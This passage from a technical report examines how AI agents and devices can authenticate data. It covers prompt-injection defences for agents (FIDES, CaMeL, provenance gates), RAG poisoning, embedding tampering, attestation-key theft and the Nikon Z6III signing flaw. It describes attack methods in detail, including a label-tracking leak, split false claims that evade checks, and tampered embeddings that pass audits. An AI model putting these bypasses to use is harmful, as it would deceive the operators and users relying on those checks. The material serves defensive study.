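Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With policies, none succeeded against either, after Costa and colleagues removed harmless cases that the benchmark had counted as successes. The policies therefore provide the security, and FIDES completes some of the tasks that they prevent the ordinary agent from completing. With policies, FIDES's average completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than the ordinary agent's, but about 34 points lower than that of the ordinary agent without policies. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with policies grew to 16 points.

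Some of the lost work is unavoidable because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies forbid.

The security result also depends on accurate labels. AgentDojo has none, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A real adapter has no list of attacks to work from. Costa and colleagues mention that DMARC could authenticate sender addresses, but they did not test labels based on authentication.

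### Later tests of CaMeL

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) compares planted commands with planted false data. Planted commands succeeded only 0.2% of the time even without an added defence, probably because developers had trained the model to resist them. Planted data succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL with its normal policies, and 0% of the time in its strict mode, which also tracks how a value affects the program's choice of steps. According to the paper, complete policies are much harder to write in real deployments.

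Garby and colleagues found a gap in that kind of tracking. Their example leaks a customer's bank balance, but the same structure could cause harm in the cold store:

```
bad = True
ok  = True
if email_says_fine: bad = False
if bad: ok = False
if ok: release("S-204")
```

If the email says all is well, `bad` becomes False and takes the email's label. The program then skips the line that sets `ok` to False. `ok` therefore keeps its trusted label and the policy allows the release, even though an untrusted email determined the value of `ok`. A guarantee should hold for every program a planning model might write, including this one, which it is unlikely to write by accident. Garby and colleagues found a second leak in the loop that reruns a failed program, because CaMeL does not track labels there.

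Their own system has machine-checked proofs that untrusted inputs cannot influence trusted results except through an explicit command that raises a label. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's completion rate.

CaMeL also has practical drawbacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that developers must document the format of every tool's output in advance, because the planning model writes its program before it sees any output. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than simple filters, partly because its programs are longer than ordinary tool calls. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing Python with a simpler language that is easier to analyse. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL on five models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini,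 and fewer than one in ten attacks succeeded on each. The FIDES paper and these evaluations all circulated as preprints.

### A proof about actions and a measurement of answers

Shkolnikov's system lets the model read untrusted text and separates properties that can be proved from those that can only be measured. It uses four ranks: the operator's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents, and web content. Ordinary code chooses the task from the highest-ranked instruction and blocks any action whose controlling inputs rank too low. Before the main model call, the same model rewrites each lower-ranked input as plain facts without commands, and the host software labels each block with its rank.

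Shkolnikov's proof concerns the code and holds for any model. Shkolnikov checked 8,729 combinations of labelled inputs and found none in which a low-ranked input changed the task or triggered an action. A short mathematical argument extends the result to longer chains of processing. The proof assumes that the operator assigned each input to the right channel and that nobody has tampered with the code.

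For the distributor, a web page cannot trigger a release, but the proof does not guarantee that the temperature is correct. If the adapter puts the manager's typed reading in the channel for refrigerator data, the spoiled vaccine is still released even though the proof holds.

The measurements concern the text of the model's answers, for one model, Gemma 4 26B:

| Test | One combined prompt | Full system |
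|---|---|---|
| Resisted planted instructions | 27% | 94% |
| Resisted planted false facts | 67% | 82% |
| Followed the higher-ranked source in a conflict | 52% | 100% |
| Credited a web fact to its source | 0% | 92% |
| Completed harmless tasks | 77% | 73% |

Most of these tests are small. The last row is based on 30 tasks, and the gain for planted false facts could be due to chance. The first row's results also depend on how the answers are graded. A simple search for the word the attacker demanded gives 25% and 85%, because it counts answers that quote the word while refusing to obey. In one real failure, the model wrote a haiku about two characters when the operator had asked for a summary of their relationship.

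When a second model adapted its attacks to the defence, the system resisted 87% of them, and none triggered an action. Each of these tests had only 30 scenarios. Shkolnikov is the sole author, and the work is an unreviewed preprint.

### Eight families of defence under the same attacks

Giovanny and colleagues tested eight families of defence against the same attacks, across a total of 3,249 sessions. A typical session had 15 turns, with an attack at the fifth designed to make the model accept a false claim, such as 1 + 1 = 1. Some attacks rewrote the model's earlier answers in the stored history, while others put an override command in the current prompt.

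| Defence | Altered histories caught | Override commands caught | Clean sessions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes, signatures or a ledger (three families) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Classic prompt-injection filters (four families) | 10% | 100% | 35–50% |
| Refusing anything that resembles an override | Not tested | 100% | 40% |
| Two "provenance-gated" variants | Not tested | 100% | 0% |

The last two rows belong to one family. The filters raised so many false alarms because they react to phrases such as "peer-reviewed", which also appear in ordinary conversation. Each filter's false-alarm rate is based on only 20 clean sessions.

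In a larger test of the hash check, the software caught 126 of 126 altered histories on each of two models and raised no alarms in 600 clean sessions. A hash comparison doesn't depend on the model, so these results mainly confirm that the software works. It caught none of the 20 attacks in which the attacker also replaced the stored hash.

One provenance gate strips forged instruction markers and passes on the rest as data, and the other rejects external content presented as an instruction. Without a defence, the two models accepted the false claim in 94.0% and 84.2% of turns after an override command. With either gate, they did so in at most 1.2% of turns, and neither gate blocked harmless requests.

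These gates still depend on wording. When the researchers stated the false claim as an accepted fact, without brackets or commands, the model adopted it in 47.7% and 49.5% of turns with the gates, compared with 48.6% without them. They tested one model, with 20 sessions per condition. A language model used as a guard instead caught 46.8% of the original override attacks and wrongly flagged 4.5% of harmless turns with similar wording.

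Splitting a false claim into harmless-looking pieces got past every check. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite adopted the claim in 19.5% of turns when it was split into three pieces and 34.1% when it was split into ten. The provenance check also cannot detect that an attacker has taken over a source, because the source's records remain consistent.

Median response times rose by 11.6% on one model and 13.8% on the other, missing the team's target of less than 5%. Hashing takes microseconds, so much of the delay probably had another cause, such as variation in the hosted models' response times. The study is another unreviewed preprint. Its figures for how often models accepted false claims cover two models and rely mostly on one automated judge, which agreed with human reviewers on 95 to 97% of a sample. The team added the gate experiments after registering its original plan and labels them exploratory.

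## How can a device prove that a measurement came from it?

When the adapter labels a reading "source = fridge-17, signature valid", it has established only that someone used a particular private key. The label is right if that key exists only inside fridge-17 and the refrigerator signs only its own measurements with it. Makers can meet the first condition fairly well with protected chips and careful record-keeping. The second is harder, and Nikon's Z6III camera failed to meet it in September 2025, a week after the company released the signing feature.

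### The life of a device key

The safest way to give a device a private key is to have the device generate it. If a factory generated the keys on an ordinary computer and copied them in, anyone who broke into that computer could impersonate every device from the production line. Instead, the maker fits a small protected chip that generates the key pair, computes signatures on request, and has no command for reading out the private key. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* describes camera prototypes, including some from Leica, Sony and Nikon, that sign photos with keys in protected hardware of this kind.

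Before the refrigerator leaves the factory, the maker reads the public key from the chip and signs a certificate that links the key to a model and serial number. IEEE 802.1AR, a standard for device identity, calls this long-lived credential the initial device identifier. It shows that the maker built the device as, say, unit 40217. The maker doesn't know that the distributor later put unit 40217 in its cold store and named it fridge-17.

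The owner adds that link by enrolling the device. The distributor's server sends the new refrigerator a random challenge, the chip signs it, and the server checks the signature against the maker's certificate. The chip then generates a second key pair, and the distributor's own certificate authority certifies the new public key as "fridge-17". The exchange doesn't show which of twenty identical refrigerators is fridge-17, but the technician can check by warming a refrigerator's probe by hand and watching whether the reading for fridge-17 rises.

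Camera makers enrol devices in different ways. Nikon owners register with Nikon Imaging Cloud, the company's online service, and apply to use the signing function. They can then load a certificate onto the camera, according to The Phoblographer. Leica builds in a dedicated chip, so the function comes with the camera. Sony sells a signing licence for $24.99 a year in the United States, as Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service* reports. An online step inconveniences photographers, but it lets the maker withdraw a certificate later.

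A device should replace its working key from time to time, in case someone has secretly copied it. The chip generates a new key pair and requests a new certificate. The server should accept the request only if it is signed with both the old working key and the factory key, because anyone who has copied the working key could sign with that key alone.

When the distributor sells or scraps fridge-17, it should revoke the "fridge-17" certificate and erase the working key. Otherwise the new owner's refrigerator can still send valid reports about the distributor's vaccines. The factory certificate stays in place so the buyer can enrol the device again.

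### Checking what software the device runs

An intruder who installs new software on the refrigerator's controller can have the chip sign a false reading of 4.1. Device attestation addresses this by providing signed evidence about the device's identity and the software it is running.

The usual vocabulary comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force's RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023). The attester is the device that produces the evidence, here fridge-17. The verifier assesses the evidence, and the relying party uses that assessment to make a decision. In the cold store, the refrigerator's maker could run the verifier as a service, and the relying party is the distributor's release software. Separating the verifier from the relying party is practical because a distributor with refrigerators from six makers can't keep track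 of every genuine firmware version.

The controller starts collecting the evidence when it powers on. Each program computes a hash of the next one before starting it and sends the hash to the protected chip, which adds it to a register as the next link in a hash chain. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value, and only a restart clears it. A malicious program therefore can't erase the record that it was loaded. The first program has to be stored in memory that nobody can rewrite, since no earlier program can hash it.

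One exchange then runs like this:

1. The release software sends fridge-17 a nonce.
2. The chip signs the nonce, the register and the public key that fridge-17 uses for its readings.
3. The release software forwards this evidence to the verifier, together with its own copy of the nonce.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the certificates above it, compares the nonces, and looks up the register value in a list of genuine firmware versions.
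5. The verifier returns a signed result, such as "unit 40217, firmware 4.2, no known faults".
6. The release software applies its own rule, perhaps accepting readings under that key for the next hour.

Step 2 includes the key for readings because without it, the release software could confirm that fridge-17 is healthy but not that the readings come from it.

RFC 9334 calls this arrangement the background-check model. In the passport model, fridge-17 instead gets a signed result from the verifier and presents it to whoever asks. That saves work if many parties use the readings, but the result may be hours old.

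The measurement of the software dates from the device's last restart, even when the nonce is fresh. If fridge-17 last restarted in March, the register shows what it loaded in March. If an intruder takes over a running program in June through a flaw in how it handles network messages, the register does not change. Attestation also identifies the software but does not show that it works correctly.

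### What reaches the signing chip

The chip signs a temperature reading only after several other parts have processed it. The probe's electrical resistance changes with the temperature around it, a converter turns that resistance into a number, and the controller applies a calibration. The signature covers the digits that the chip receives after these steps.

If a warehouse worker leaves an ice pack beside the probe, fridge-17 signs a reading of 4.1 °C while the vaccine on the top shelf is at 10 °C, and attestation does not detect the problem. A dishonest worker could get the same result permanently by replacing the probe with a fixed resistor that costs a few cents.

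A device's clock is also a sensor, and the time it records can be wrong even when the device signs it. Canon (2026) announced an image authentication system for news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and explained in a footnote that the signed capture time comes from the camera's internal clock and may not match the actual time. The system also adds timestamps from outside authorities, which prove that a photo existed by a certain moment but not how long before then it was taken.

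The depth check in Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* extends authentication beyond the camera to the scene in front of it, since it can reveal that a picture was taken of a screen. heise online's *Photo news* argues that the worry about photographed screens is overstated, because a picture of the US President taken off a monitor by an unknown person has little credibility anyway. That may be true for a picture editor who knows the agency's photographers, but it does not help with a refrigerator's readings, which cannot be judged by a photographer's reputation.

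### Galileo's signed navigation messages

A temperature can't carry a signature, but some devices measure signals that contain messages, and a message can be signed. Satellite navigation receivers are the best example. Suppose the truck that collects shipment S-204 has a tracker with such a receiver, and the distributor wants to know whether the truck stayed on the approved route. Each satellite broadcasts its orbit and clock data, and the receiver calculates its position from these data and the signals' arrival times. For decades, civilian signals carried no proof of who sent them, so anyone with a suitable transmitter could imitate them.

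In July 2025, Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, began operating Open Service Navigation Message Authentication, which helps receivers detect forged navigation data. The satellites add message authentication codes to their data and broadcast the key about 30 seconds after the codes. If receivers held the key in advance, anyone with a receiver could use it to forge messages. By the time a forger learns the key, receivers no longer accept new codes made with it. Each key hashes to the one before it, so a receiver can check a new key against an older one, and a digital signature covers the start of this chain of keys.

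The receiver needs its own clock, accurate to within about half a minute, to know that a message arrived before its key became public. An attacker who can set that clock back can forge messages with keys that are already public. A recording of the messages also proves little to the health inspector, because anyone can compute the codes once the keys are public.

Authenticating the message does not protect its arrival time. An attacker can receive genuine signals at one place and rebroadcast them at another with every bit intact. The tracker in a truck parked in a lock-up would then calculate the position of the attacker's antenna, which could be moving along the approved route. Delaying one satellite's signal by a millionth of a second adds about 300 metres to the measured distance. The codes don't prevent jamming, which drowns out the signals. They also protect only the signals coming into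 the receiver. A driver who controls the tracker can make it report any position, so the distributor still needs a device key and attestation to protect the tracker's reports.

### The Nikon Z6III

Nikon released firmware 2.00 for the Z6III on 27 August 2025. Nikon's *Z6III Firmware* lists among the changes support for the Nikon Authenticity Service, which attaches signed provenance under the C2PA standard. The service was in beta, but any registered owner in a participating country could use it.

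A week later, Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025) carried a report from Adam Horshack, a photographer who owned two Z6 IIIs and had enabled signing on only one. He had made that camera sign a picture taken by the other.

He used the multiple-exposure function, which blends several frames into one JPEG file. The first frame can be a raw file, meaning unprocessed sensor data, that is already on the memory card. The camera accepted any valid Z6III raw file, whichever Z6III had taken it. Horshack photographed a graphic reading "Hacked by Horshack" with the unsigned camera, moved the card to the signing camera, and took the second frame with the lens cap on. In the blending mode he chose, the brighter of the two values wins at each pixel. The second frame was black, with a value of about zero everywhere, so for a pixel of brightness p in the first frame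 the result was

max( p, 0 ) = p

and the finished picture was the first frame. The camera signed it, and the online checking tool of the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group that promotes C2PA, accepted it.

The trick also worked with an image that was not a photograph. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users* reports that later in September, Horshack wrote a program that packs any digital image into Nikon's raw format. He used it to put an image of a pug flying an airliner, made with Google's Gemini, into a raw file from his non-signing camera, then repeated the trick. The result had a valid signature, although its colours were wrong because he had not finished that part of the program.

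Nikon confirmed a fault on 4 September and suspended the service the next day, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue*. Later that month it told registered users that it would revoke every certificate it had issued since the launch, and that the credentials on their existing pictures no longer counted as proof of provenance. Photographers who had never used the multiple-exposure function lost their credentials as well. After a key theft, a company can try to preserve signatures made before the theft. Here nobody had stolen a key, and the camera had been able to sign imported pictures from the first day, so there was no earlier period whose signatures could be trusted.

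#### What the camera agreed to sign

The firmware treated every file the camera saved as a picture recorded by its own sensor, but one menu option let the camera save a picture that its sensor had not recorded. Horshack used this flaw without breaking any cryptography, as he pointed out.

PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* suggests two fixes. The camera could reject unsigned files as the first frame of a multiple exposure, or stop signing multiple exposures. The second is simpler and would inconvenience photographers little, since few people need proof of origin for a composite image.

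Attestation would not have prevented the first forgery, because the camera was running Nikon's genuine firmware and a verifier would have approved it. It would have helped afterwards, because a verifier could have stopped approving version 2.00 the same day. PetaPixel hoped for something similar, a way to switch off signing on cameras without a specified firmware version.

Other devices have similar menu options. After a repair, a refrigerator's controller might let a technician load the old temperature history from a USB stick. If the chip signs that history in the same format as new readings, the technician can make fridge-17 sign any history. Zsystemuser's *Content Inauthentication* argues that content authentication has to be completely secure against such edge cases, but no maker will achieve that for a camera with hundreds of menu options. heise online more usefully proposes that the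 companies behind the standard check each other's firmware for such gaps before release, even if this delays products.

#### How revocation reached the people checking

Suspending the service stopped new cameras from getting certificates. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, cameras that already had one could keep signing until their owner connected them to Nikon Imaging Cloud, which removed the certificate. A forger therefore had good reason to avoid connecting the camera, which an honest owner would eventually do.

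Revocation was supposed to deal with those cameras and with the pictures already in circulation, but it works only if the verifier checks whether a certificate has been revoked. Nikon switched off its own verification site for all its cameras, while other sites continued to accept the forged pictures. Because the standard software already contained a revocation check, heise online's conclusion that C2PA probably had no plan for recalling certificates globally seems too harsh. The available tools left the check off by default, and when Horshack forced it to run, his forgeries failed. He asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source checking program, to turn it on by default. He also told PetaPixel that he thought Nikon had done everything it could.

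One reason to leave the check off is that an online query adds delay and can fail to connect. It can also reveal to the certificate authority which certificate someone is examining. As a compromise, the signer can attach, or "staple", a signed statement from the authority that the certificate is good. Software published in 2026 still takes different approaches. Docs.rs' *encypher-c2pa 1.0.0* describes a checking library that never goes online and reads revocation evidence only from stapled statements. In Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.85.2*, the code for another library makes the online query depend on a policy setting.

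A stapled statement can't show that a certificate was revoked later. Suppose a camera signs a forged picture on 3 September and staples that day's "good" statement, and its certificate is revoked two weeks later. A verifier that never goes online will still find only the good statement. According to a comment in Google's *ocsp verifier*, under the C2PA specification one good statement is enough to treat the certificate as not revoked. That rule makes sense if the key leaked only after the signing, but it gives the wrong answer if the device was already signing things it should not have.

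Nikon said it would announce the return of the service once it had fixed the problem. By October 2026 it had released firmware 2.01. What Digital Camera's *Nikon Z6 lll gets shooting boost* lists changes affecting exposure, autofocus, lens support and freezing during continuous shooting, but does not mention multiple exposure or authenticity. Nikon may have fixed the flaw without listing it, but at the end of 2026 it was unclear whether it had, or whether the service was running again. Sony opened its verification service to individual photographers on 2 December 2026.

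### Attacks on the attestation key

Everything so far assumes that the private key stays in the chip. Research published in September and October 2025 showed that this assumption can fail on server processors when the attacker has physical access to the machine.

Some Intel and AMD processors can run a program in encrypted memory that even the machine's owner is not supposed to read, and can attest to outsiders which program is running. A company might use this to show an inspector that its AI agent runs on agreed software in someone else's data centre. Three attacks, *Battering RAM*, *WireTap* and *TEE.fail*, placed a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. The *WireTap* team, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recovered an attestation key from an Intel server. *TEE.fail* extended the approach to newer memory and to AMD machines, where the team extracted signing keys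 from programs in protected memory. The equipment for *WireTap* and *TEE.fail* cost less than $1,000 each, and the board for *Battering RAM* cost about $50.

An attacker who has an attestation key can produce valid evidence that a machine is running software it is not running, even if the machine has no protection. Many verifiers check only that the evidence comes from a genuine processor, so the attacker can use one stolen key for any number of fake servers. A verifier that accepts only a list of specific machines in known buildings limits the harm to the machine whose key leaked.

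Intel and AMD both replied that they don't claim these products can resist physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix. That limit may be reasonable for a large cloud company with guards and locked cages, but it is a poor fit for device attestation in a warehouse, where the people with a motive to lie about the temperature can open the cabinet. Designers of dedicated signing chips, the type used in bank cards, expect attackers to have physical possession of the chip. The 2025 results don't show that such chips are broken, but they are a reason to ask a refrigerator maker which kind of hardware holds the key.

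### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it makes harder | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Signing nearer the sensor | False values from the controller, a memory card or a gateway | The ice pack; errors in later processing |
| Tamper-resistant hardware | Extracting the key; opening the device unnoticed | The ice pack; genuine software that signs the wrong thing |
| Several sensors | One misplaced, broken or replaced probe | A fault or an attack that affects all of them |
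| Short-lived certificates | Long use of a stolen key or faulty device | Anything signed while the certificate was valid |

Signing the data as they leave the sensor would have stopped Horshack's trick. The journalist Michael J. Hußmann, quoted by heise online, argues that a picture's origin can be securely documented only when the camera stores the file. The Z6III did sign at that stage, but the imported picture was already in the pipeline. If the camera signs the sensor data instead, it must then adjust colours and compress the image, which changes the signed bytes. Someone must therefore keep the signed raw file as evidence, or trust the software that made the JPEG. Signing at the source is easier with a temperature probe, because its output is one number. A probe with its own chip could sign that number before the controller receives it, though the probe would cost more.

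Tamper resistance ranges from a seal on the case to a mesh of fine wires that makes the device erase its key when someone drills through it. How much of it is worth buying depends on how much a forger could gain. If hiding the spoilage of a shipment is worth €40,000 to someone, a seal they can replace for €50 offers little protection.

Extra probes are probably the distributor's best first purchase, because a careless worker with an ice pack is more likely than a thief who can extract keys. If probes on the top, middle and bottom shelves must all stay between 2 and 8 °C, one ice pack can no longer hide a warm top shelf. The probes should not all depend on one controller, because it could change all three readings.

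Short-lived certificates reduce reliance on revocation. If fridge-17 needs a new certificate every day, the distributor can refuse to issue one, and even a verifier that never checks for revocation will reject the fridge's readings within 24 hours. This suits live readings better than photographs. A photograph has to remain verifiable for years after the certificate expires, so the verifier checks whether the certificate was valid at the time of signing, and the pug photograph would still pass. An offline camera with its clock set back could also keep signing with an expired certificate, unless the verifier requires a timestamp from an outside source.

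Daily renewal also creates a new way to fail. If the distributor's certificate server goes down on a Friday evening, every refrigerator's certificate will have expired by Saturday night. The release software should then hold every shipment, although nothing is wrong with the vaccine. A certificate that lasts a week would survive the weekend, but it would also let a thief use a stolen key for up to a week.

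## How can retrieved documents be authenticated?

A genuine reading of 4.1 °C supports release only if 4.1 °C is within the permitted range, which the distributor's agent has to look up. Suppose the vaccine's manufacturer publishes storage instructions, now in revision 3, with a range of 2 to 8 °C. The distributor stores them with thousands of other documents, and its software copies the relevant passages into the model's input whenever the agent needs them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If a passage with a range of 2 to 12 °C gets into the agent's input, the agent may release spoiled vaccine even though the temperature reading is authentic.

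### From the publisher to the prompt

The manufacturer can sign the file it publishes. The distributor's software then processes that file in six steps, and the link to the manufacturer can break at each one:

| Step | What the software does | How the link can break |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Downloads the file or accepts an upload | Someone uploads an altered copy, or the software discards the signature |
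| Splitting | Cuts the text into short passages | The signature covers the whole file, so no single passage verifies |
| Embedding | Turns each passage into a list of numbers | The numbers may not represent the passage |
| Indexing | Stores text and numbers in a vector database | Anyone with write access can change the text, the numbers or the source name |
| Search | Finds the passages closest to the question | The search service can omit a passage or return an old revision |
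| Insertion | Copies the passages into the prompt | The software can attach the wrong source name |

The list of numbers is called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions, so the software compares a question with a passage by measuring the angle between their embeddings. Many programs use the cosine of that angle, which is 1 when the directions are identical and falls as they move apart.

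The manufacturer can keep passages verifiable after a document is split by building a Merkle tree over them and signing its root. Anyone can then verify one passage out of 1,024 using a proof of ten hashes, or 320 bytes. *TrustRAG* (Liu, Che and Li, 2026) describes Proof-Carrying Answers, a protocol by Shukla and Joshi that attaches such a proof to every retrieved passage. The system makes a claim only if every passage supporting it passes the check, and otherwise declines to answer.

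### Poisoned document stores

An attacker who cannot alter the manufacturer's instructions may still be able to add a document. *PoisonedRAG*, which Zou, Geng and colleagues presented at a security conference in August 2025, showed that crafted texts in a document store can make a model give an answer the attacker chose. Each text must rank high in the search and then cause the model to give that answer. For example, it could open with the expected question, "What is the permitted temperature for this vaccine?", and continue with "Since June the range has been 2 to 12 °C."

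Current models don't reliably reject false information in retrieved documents. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 often adopted a false answer planted in an ordinary-looking passage. Their test put the passage directly in the prompt, so the success rate of a full attack also depends on whether the search retrieves the passage.

Software that screens new text for false statements is unreliable too. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) tested a small model that judges whether one sentence contradicts another. On updates that nearly copied the original but changed one fact, the model scored 0.18 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) because it treated them as agreeing with the original. A search for near-copies scored 0.998, but an attacker can defeat it by rewriting the whole passage.

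### Signed knowledge packs

A store can instead restrict who may change what. In an earlier study, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis proposed signed "knowledge packs" for devices that work offline. Each pack contains passages, a list of changes to make, signatures, and usually the passages' embeddings.

The holder of a content key can add passages, but replacing or deleting an existing one requires signatures from a minimum number of editors. A thief who steals the content key therefore can't replace revision 3 of the storage instructions, but can add a false document alongside it.

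Packs also carry version numbers, and a device rejects any pack older than the one it has. This prevents a rollback, in which an attacker resends a genuine old pack to bring back revision 2. A transparency log helps expose a publisher that issues two conflicting continuations of the same history. A device that has been offline since March still can't detect that a newer pack came out in June.

In a test with 19 updates, the checks rejected all 12 attacks on a pack's structure, such as forged or out-of-order changes. The content checks did worse, blocking a harmless addition and mishandling a poisoned one that did not overlap with existing text. In the earlier study, a poisoned pack with valid signatures passed every check.

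### Signing each embedding

Packs include embeddings because small devices compute them slowly. A Raspberry Pi 5, a computer the size of a bank card, took about 29 minutes to embed 950 passages with one of the larger models. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) surveyed seven widely used vector stores, the databases that hold embeddings, in May 2026 and found that none had a built-in check on whether stored embeddings were intact.

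Wanger demonstrated the gap by hiding data in embeddings, as an employee might to smuggle out confidential documents. When he encoded the data as small rotations of the embeddings, two statistical detectors did no better than chance. Search quality was also unchanged, with the right passage ranked first for 82.8% of questions before and after.

Wanger's remedy, VectorPin, signs each embedding. The signature covers a hash of the passage, a hash of the embedding, the name of the embedding model and a timestamp. A failed check also shows what went wrong. A changed embedding may be an attack and justifies quarantine, while a changed passage may only mean that someone updated the text and forgot to sign it again.

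Checking the hash requires the exact original embedding. Some databases keep only a compressed version, so the distributor would have to store the originals separately. Wanger acknowledges that VectorPin offers no protection if an attacker has the private key or gets a malicious embedding signed.

*Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhou, Feng and Yang, 2025) protects shared passages with a single message authentication code over the text and its embedding, and encrypts users' private passages. An administrator who computes the code over a false embedding defeats this design too. The security proof assumes that keys stay inside protected hardware such as Intel's, but *WireTap* broke this kind of protection with physical access to a server.

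### A valid signature on a misleading embedding

An insider with the manufacturer's content key could ship accurate text with false embeddings. The signature would be valid, and a reviewer who read the text would find nothing wrong. But when the agent searched for the permitted temperature, it would get a passage about the colour of the packaging, because that passage's false embedding is close to the query's.

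The distributor could recompute each embedding from the text and compare the two versions. They rarely match exactly, because different computers add the same numbers in a different order and round differently. A verifier therefore accepts an embedding if its cosine with the recomputed one is at least some tolerance τ. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis worked out how much an attacker can change an embedding and still pass this check.

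Let θ₁ be the angle between the question and the right passage, and θ₂ the angle between the question and the nearest wrong passage. The difference, m = θ₂ − θ₁, is the question's margin. A tolerance of τ lets the attacker turn any embedding by up to α = arccos τ. The best move is to turn the wrong passage straight towards the question, which reduces its angle to θ₂ − α. The wrong passage then ranks first if

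θ₂ − α < θ₁, which is the same as m < α.

At a tolerance of 0.99, α is about 8.1°. If the right passage lies 40° from the question and the wrong one 45°, the attacker can bring the wrong one to 36.9° and win. Over a set of questions, the exposed share is

(number of questions with m < arccos τ) / (number of questions)

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis call this the margin law. For five questions with margins of 3°, 5°, 7°, 12° and 20°, a tolerance of 0.99 exposes the three with margins below 8.1°, or 60%. If the attacker can also turn the right passage's embedding away from the question, the limit doubles to 16.2° and the question with a 12° margin is exposed too.

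A distributor can compute this share from its own documents and past questions without carrying out an attack. The formula's predictions exactly matched a simulated attack on a set of 300 questions, which was expected because the simulated attacker made the move that the formula describes.

### How many questions a tolerance exposes

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured margins on SQuAD 2.0, a standard set of questions about short passages, with two embedding models. The median margins were 5.2° for BGE-M3 and 7.4° for MiniLM, so small tolerances already matter. The table shows the share of questions exposed to an attacker who knows the exact question and to one who knows only other questions about the same passage:

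| Tolerance | Angle | Exact question, BGE-M3 | Exact question, MiniLM | Similar questions, BGE-M3 | Similar questions, MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99999976 | 0.04° | 0.49% | 0.24% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| 0.999 | 2.56° | 24.6% | 16.8% | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.99 | 8.11° | 74.9% | 54.7% | 21.7% | 10.2% |
| 0.95 | 18.19° | 99.6% | 91.9% | 62.2% | 30.8% |
| 0.904 | 25.31° | 100% | 98.4% | 81.2% | 44.0% |

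The top row reflects rounding differences between two types of processor. The bottom row reflects the 8-bit integer arithmetic that small devices often use to save time. On the Raspberry Pi, this arithmetic shifted honest MiniLM embeddings so much that a verifier needed a tolerance of 0.904 to accept 1,743 of 1,745. The researchers did not measure the shift for BGE-M3, so its bottom row assumes an equally large one.

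These shares cover only questions for which the right passage ranked first before the attack, which was 78% of answerable questions with BGE-M3 and 70% with MiniLM. They also count each question separately. A single tampered store may not affect all the exposed questions, because turning an embedding towards one question may turn it away from another. At the tightest tolerances, some of the exposure is harmless because the "wrong" passage is a copy of the right one. Across five document collections, rounding differences exposed up to 5.5% of questions, or up to 1.2% excluding exact copies.

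Databases make the problem worse by compressing embeddings. An audit that compares a stored embedding with a fresh one must tolerate the error that compression introduces, and an attacker can use the same tolerance:

| Storage format | Largest honest error | Questions exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per number | 0.03° | 0–5.2% |
| 8 bits per number | 0.35–0.56° | 2.0–14.5% |
| 4 bits per number | 5.8–9.6° | 55–89% |
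| Product quantisation | 23–40° | 99.7–100% |
| Plus or minus sign only | 41–47° | 100% |

Product quantisation cuts an embedding into pieces and replaces each piece with the number of the most similar entry in a "codebook", which here has 256 entries. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis carried out an attack on this format using FAISS, a widely used search library, with 57,638 documents. They tampered with one document's embedding for each of 60 questions. All 60 tampered embeddings passed the audit, and the attacker's document ranked first for 15 of the questions (25%). That is far below the law's 100%, partly because the attacker could only choose from the codebook's entries. A better attack might succeed more often.

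### From a wrong passage to a wrong answer

A wrong passage ranked first does harm only if it changes the answer. To test whether it does, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis ran Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model from 2024, on the Raspberry Pi with 100 answerable questions. They added an editorial note stating that the requested information was not in the collection, then turned the note's embedding towards each question's embedding as far as the verifier allowed.

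| Condition | Note among the three passages shown | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 75% | 13% |
| Attack, tolerance 0.999 | 2% | 74% | 13% |
| Attack, tolerance 0.904 | 94% | 39% | 50% |

The stricter check nearly stopped the attack, although under the margin law about 17% to 25% of questions are at risk at that tolerance. The law assumes the attacker uses the nearest wrong passage, which already lies close to the question. A fixed note on another subject lies further away, so it needs a larger turn.

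The attack mostly made the model refuse to answer. Refusals rose by 37 percentage points, while wrong answers went from 12% to 11%. In the cold store, an agent that can't find the permitted range should hold the shipment, which costs money but harms nobody. A note with a false range would be more dangerous, but a reviewer would be more likely to catch it. The experiment assumes that the editorial note passed review, and larger models might have ignored it.

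### Checking the codes

The simplest remedy is for the device to throw away the embeddings it received and compute them all itself, so that the publisher has no influence through the embeddings. With MiniLM, the Raspberry Pi took 72.9 seconds for 1,745 passages, or 41.6 seconds with 8-bit integers.

For databases that compress embeddings, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis propose comparing the compressed codes instead of measuring an angle. Honest codes can still differ where a value falls on a rounding boundary. Suppose a format rounds to two decimals. If the publisher's computer gets 0.3150001 and the verifier's gets 0.3149999, they will store 0.32 and 0.31. The check handles this case in five steps:

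1. The verifier recomputes the embedding from the text.
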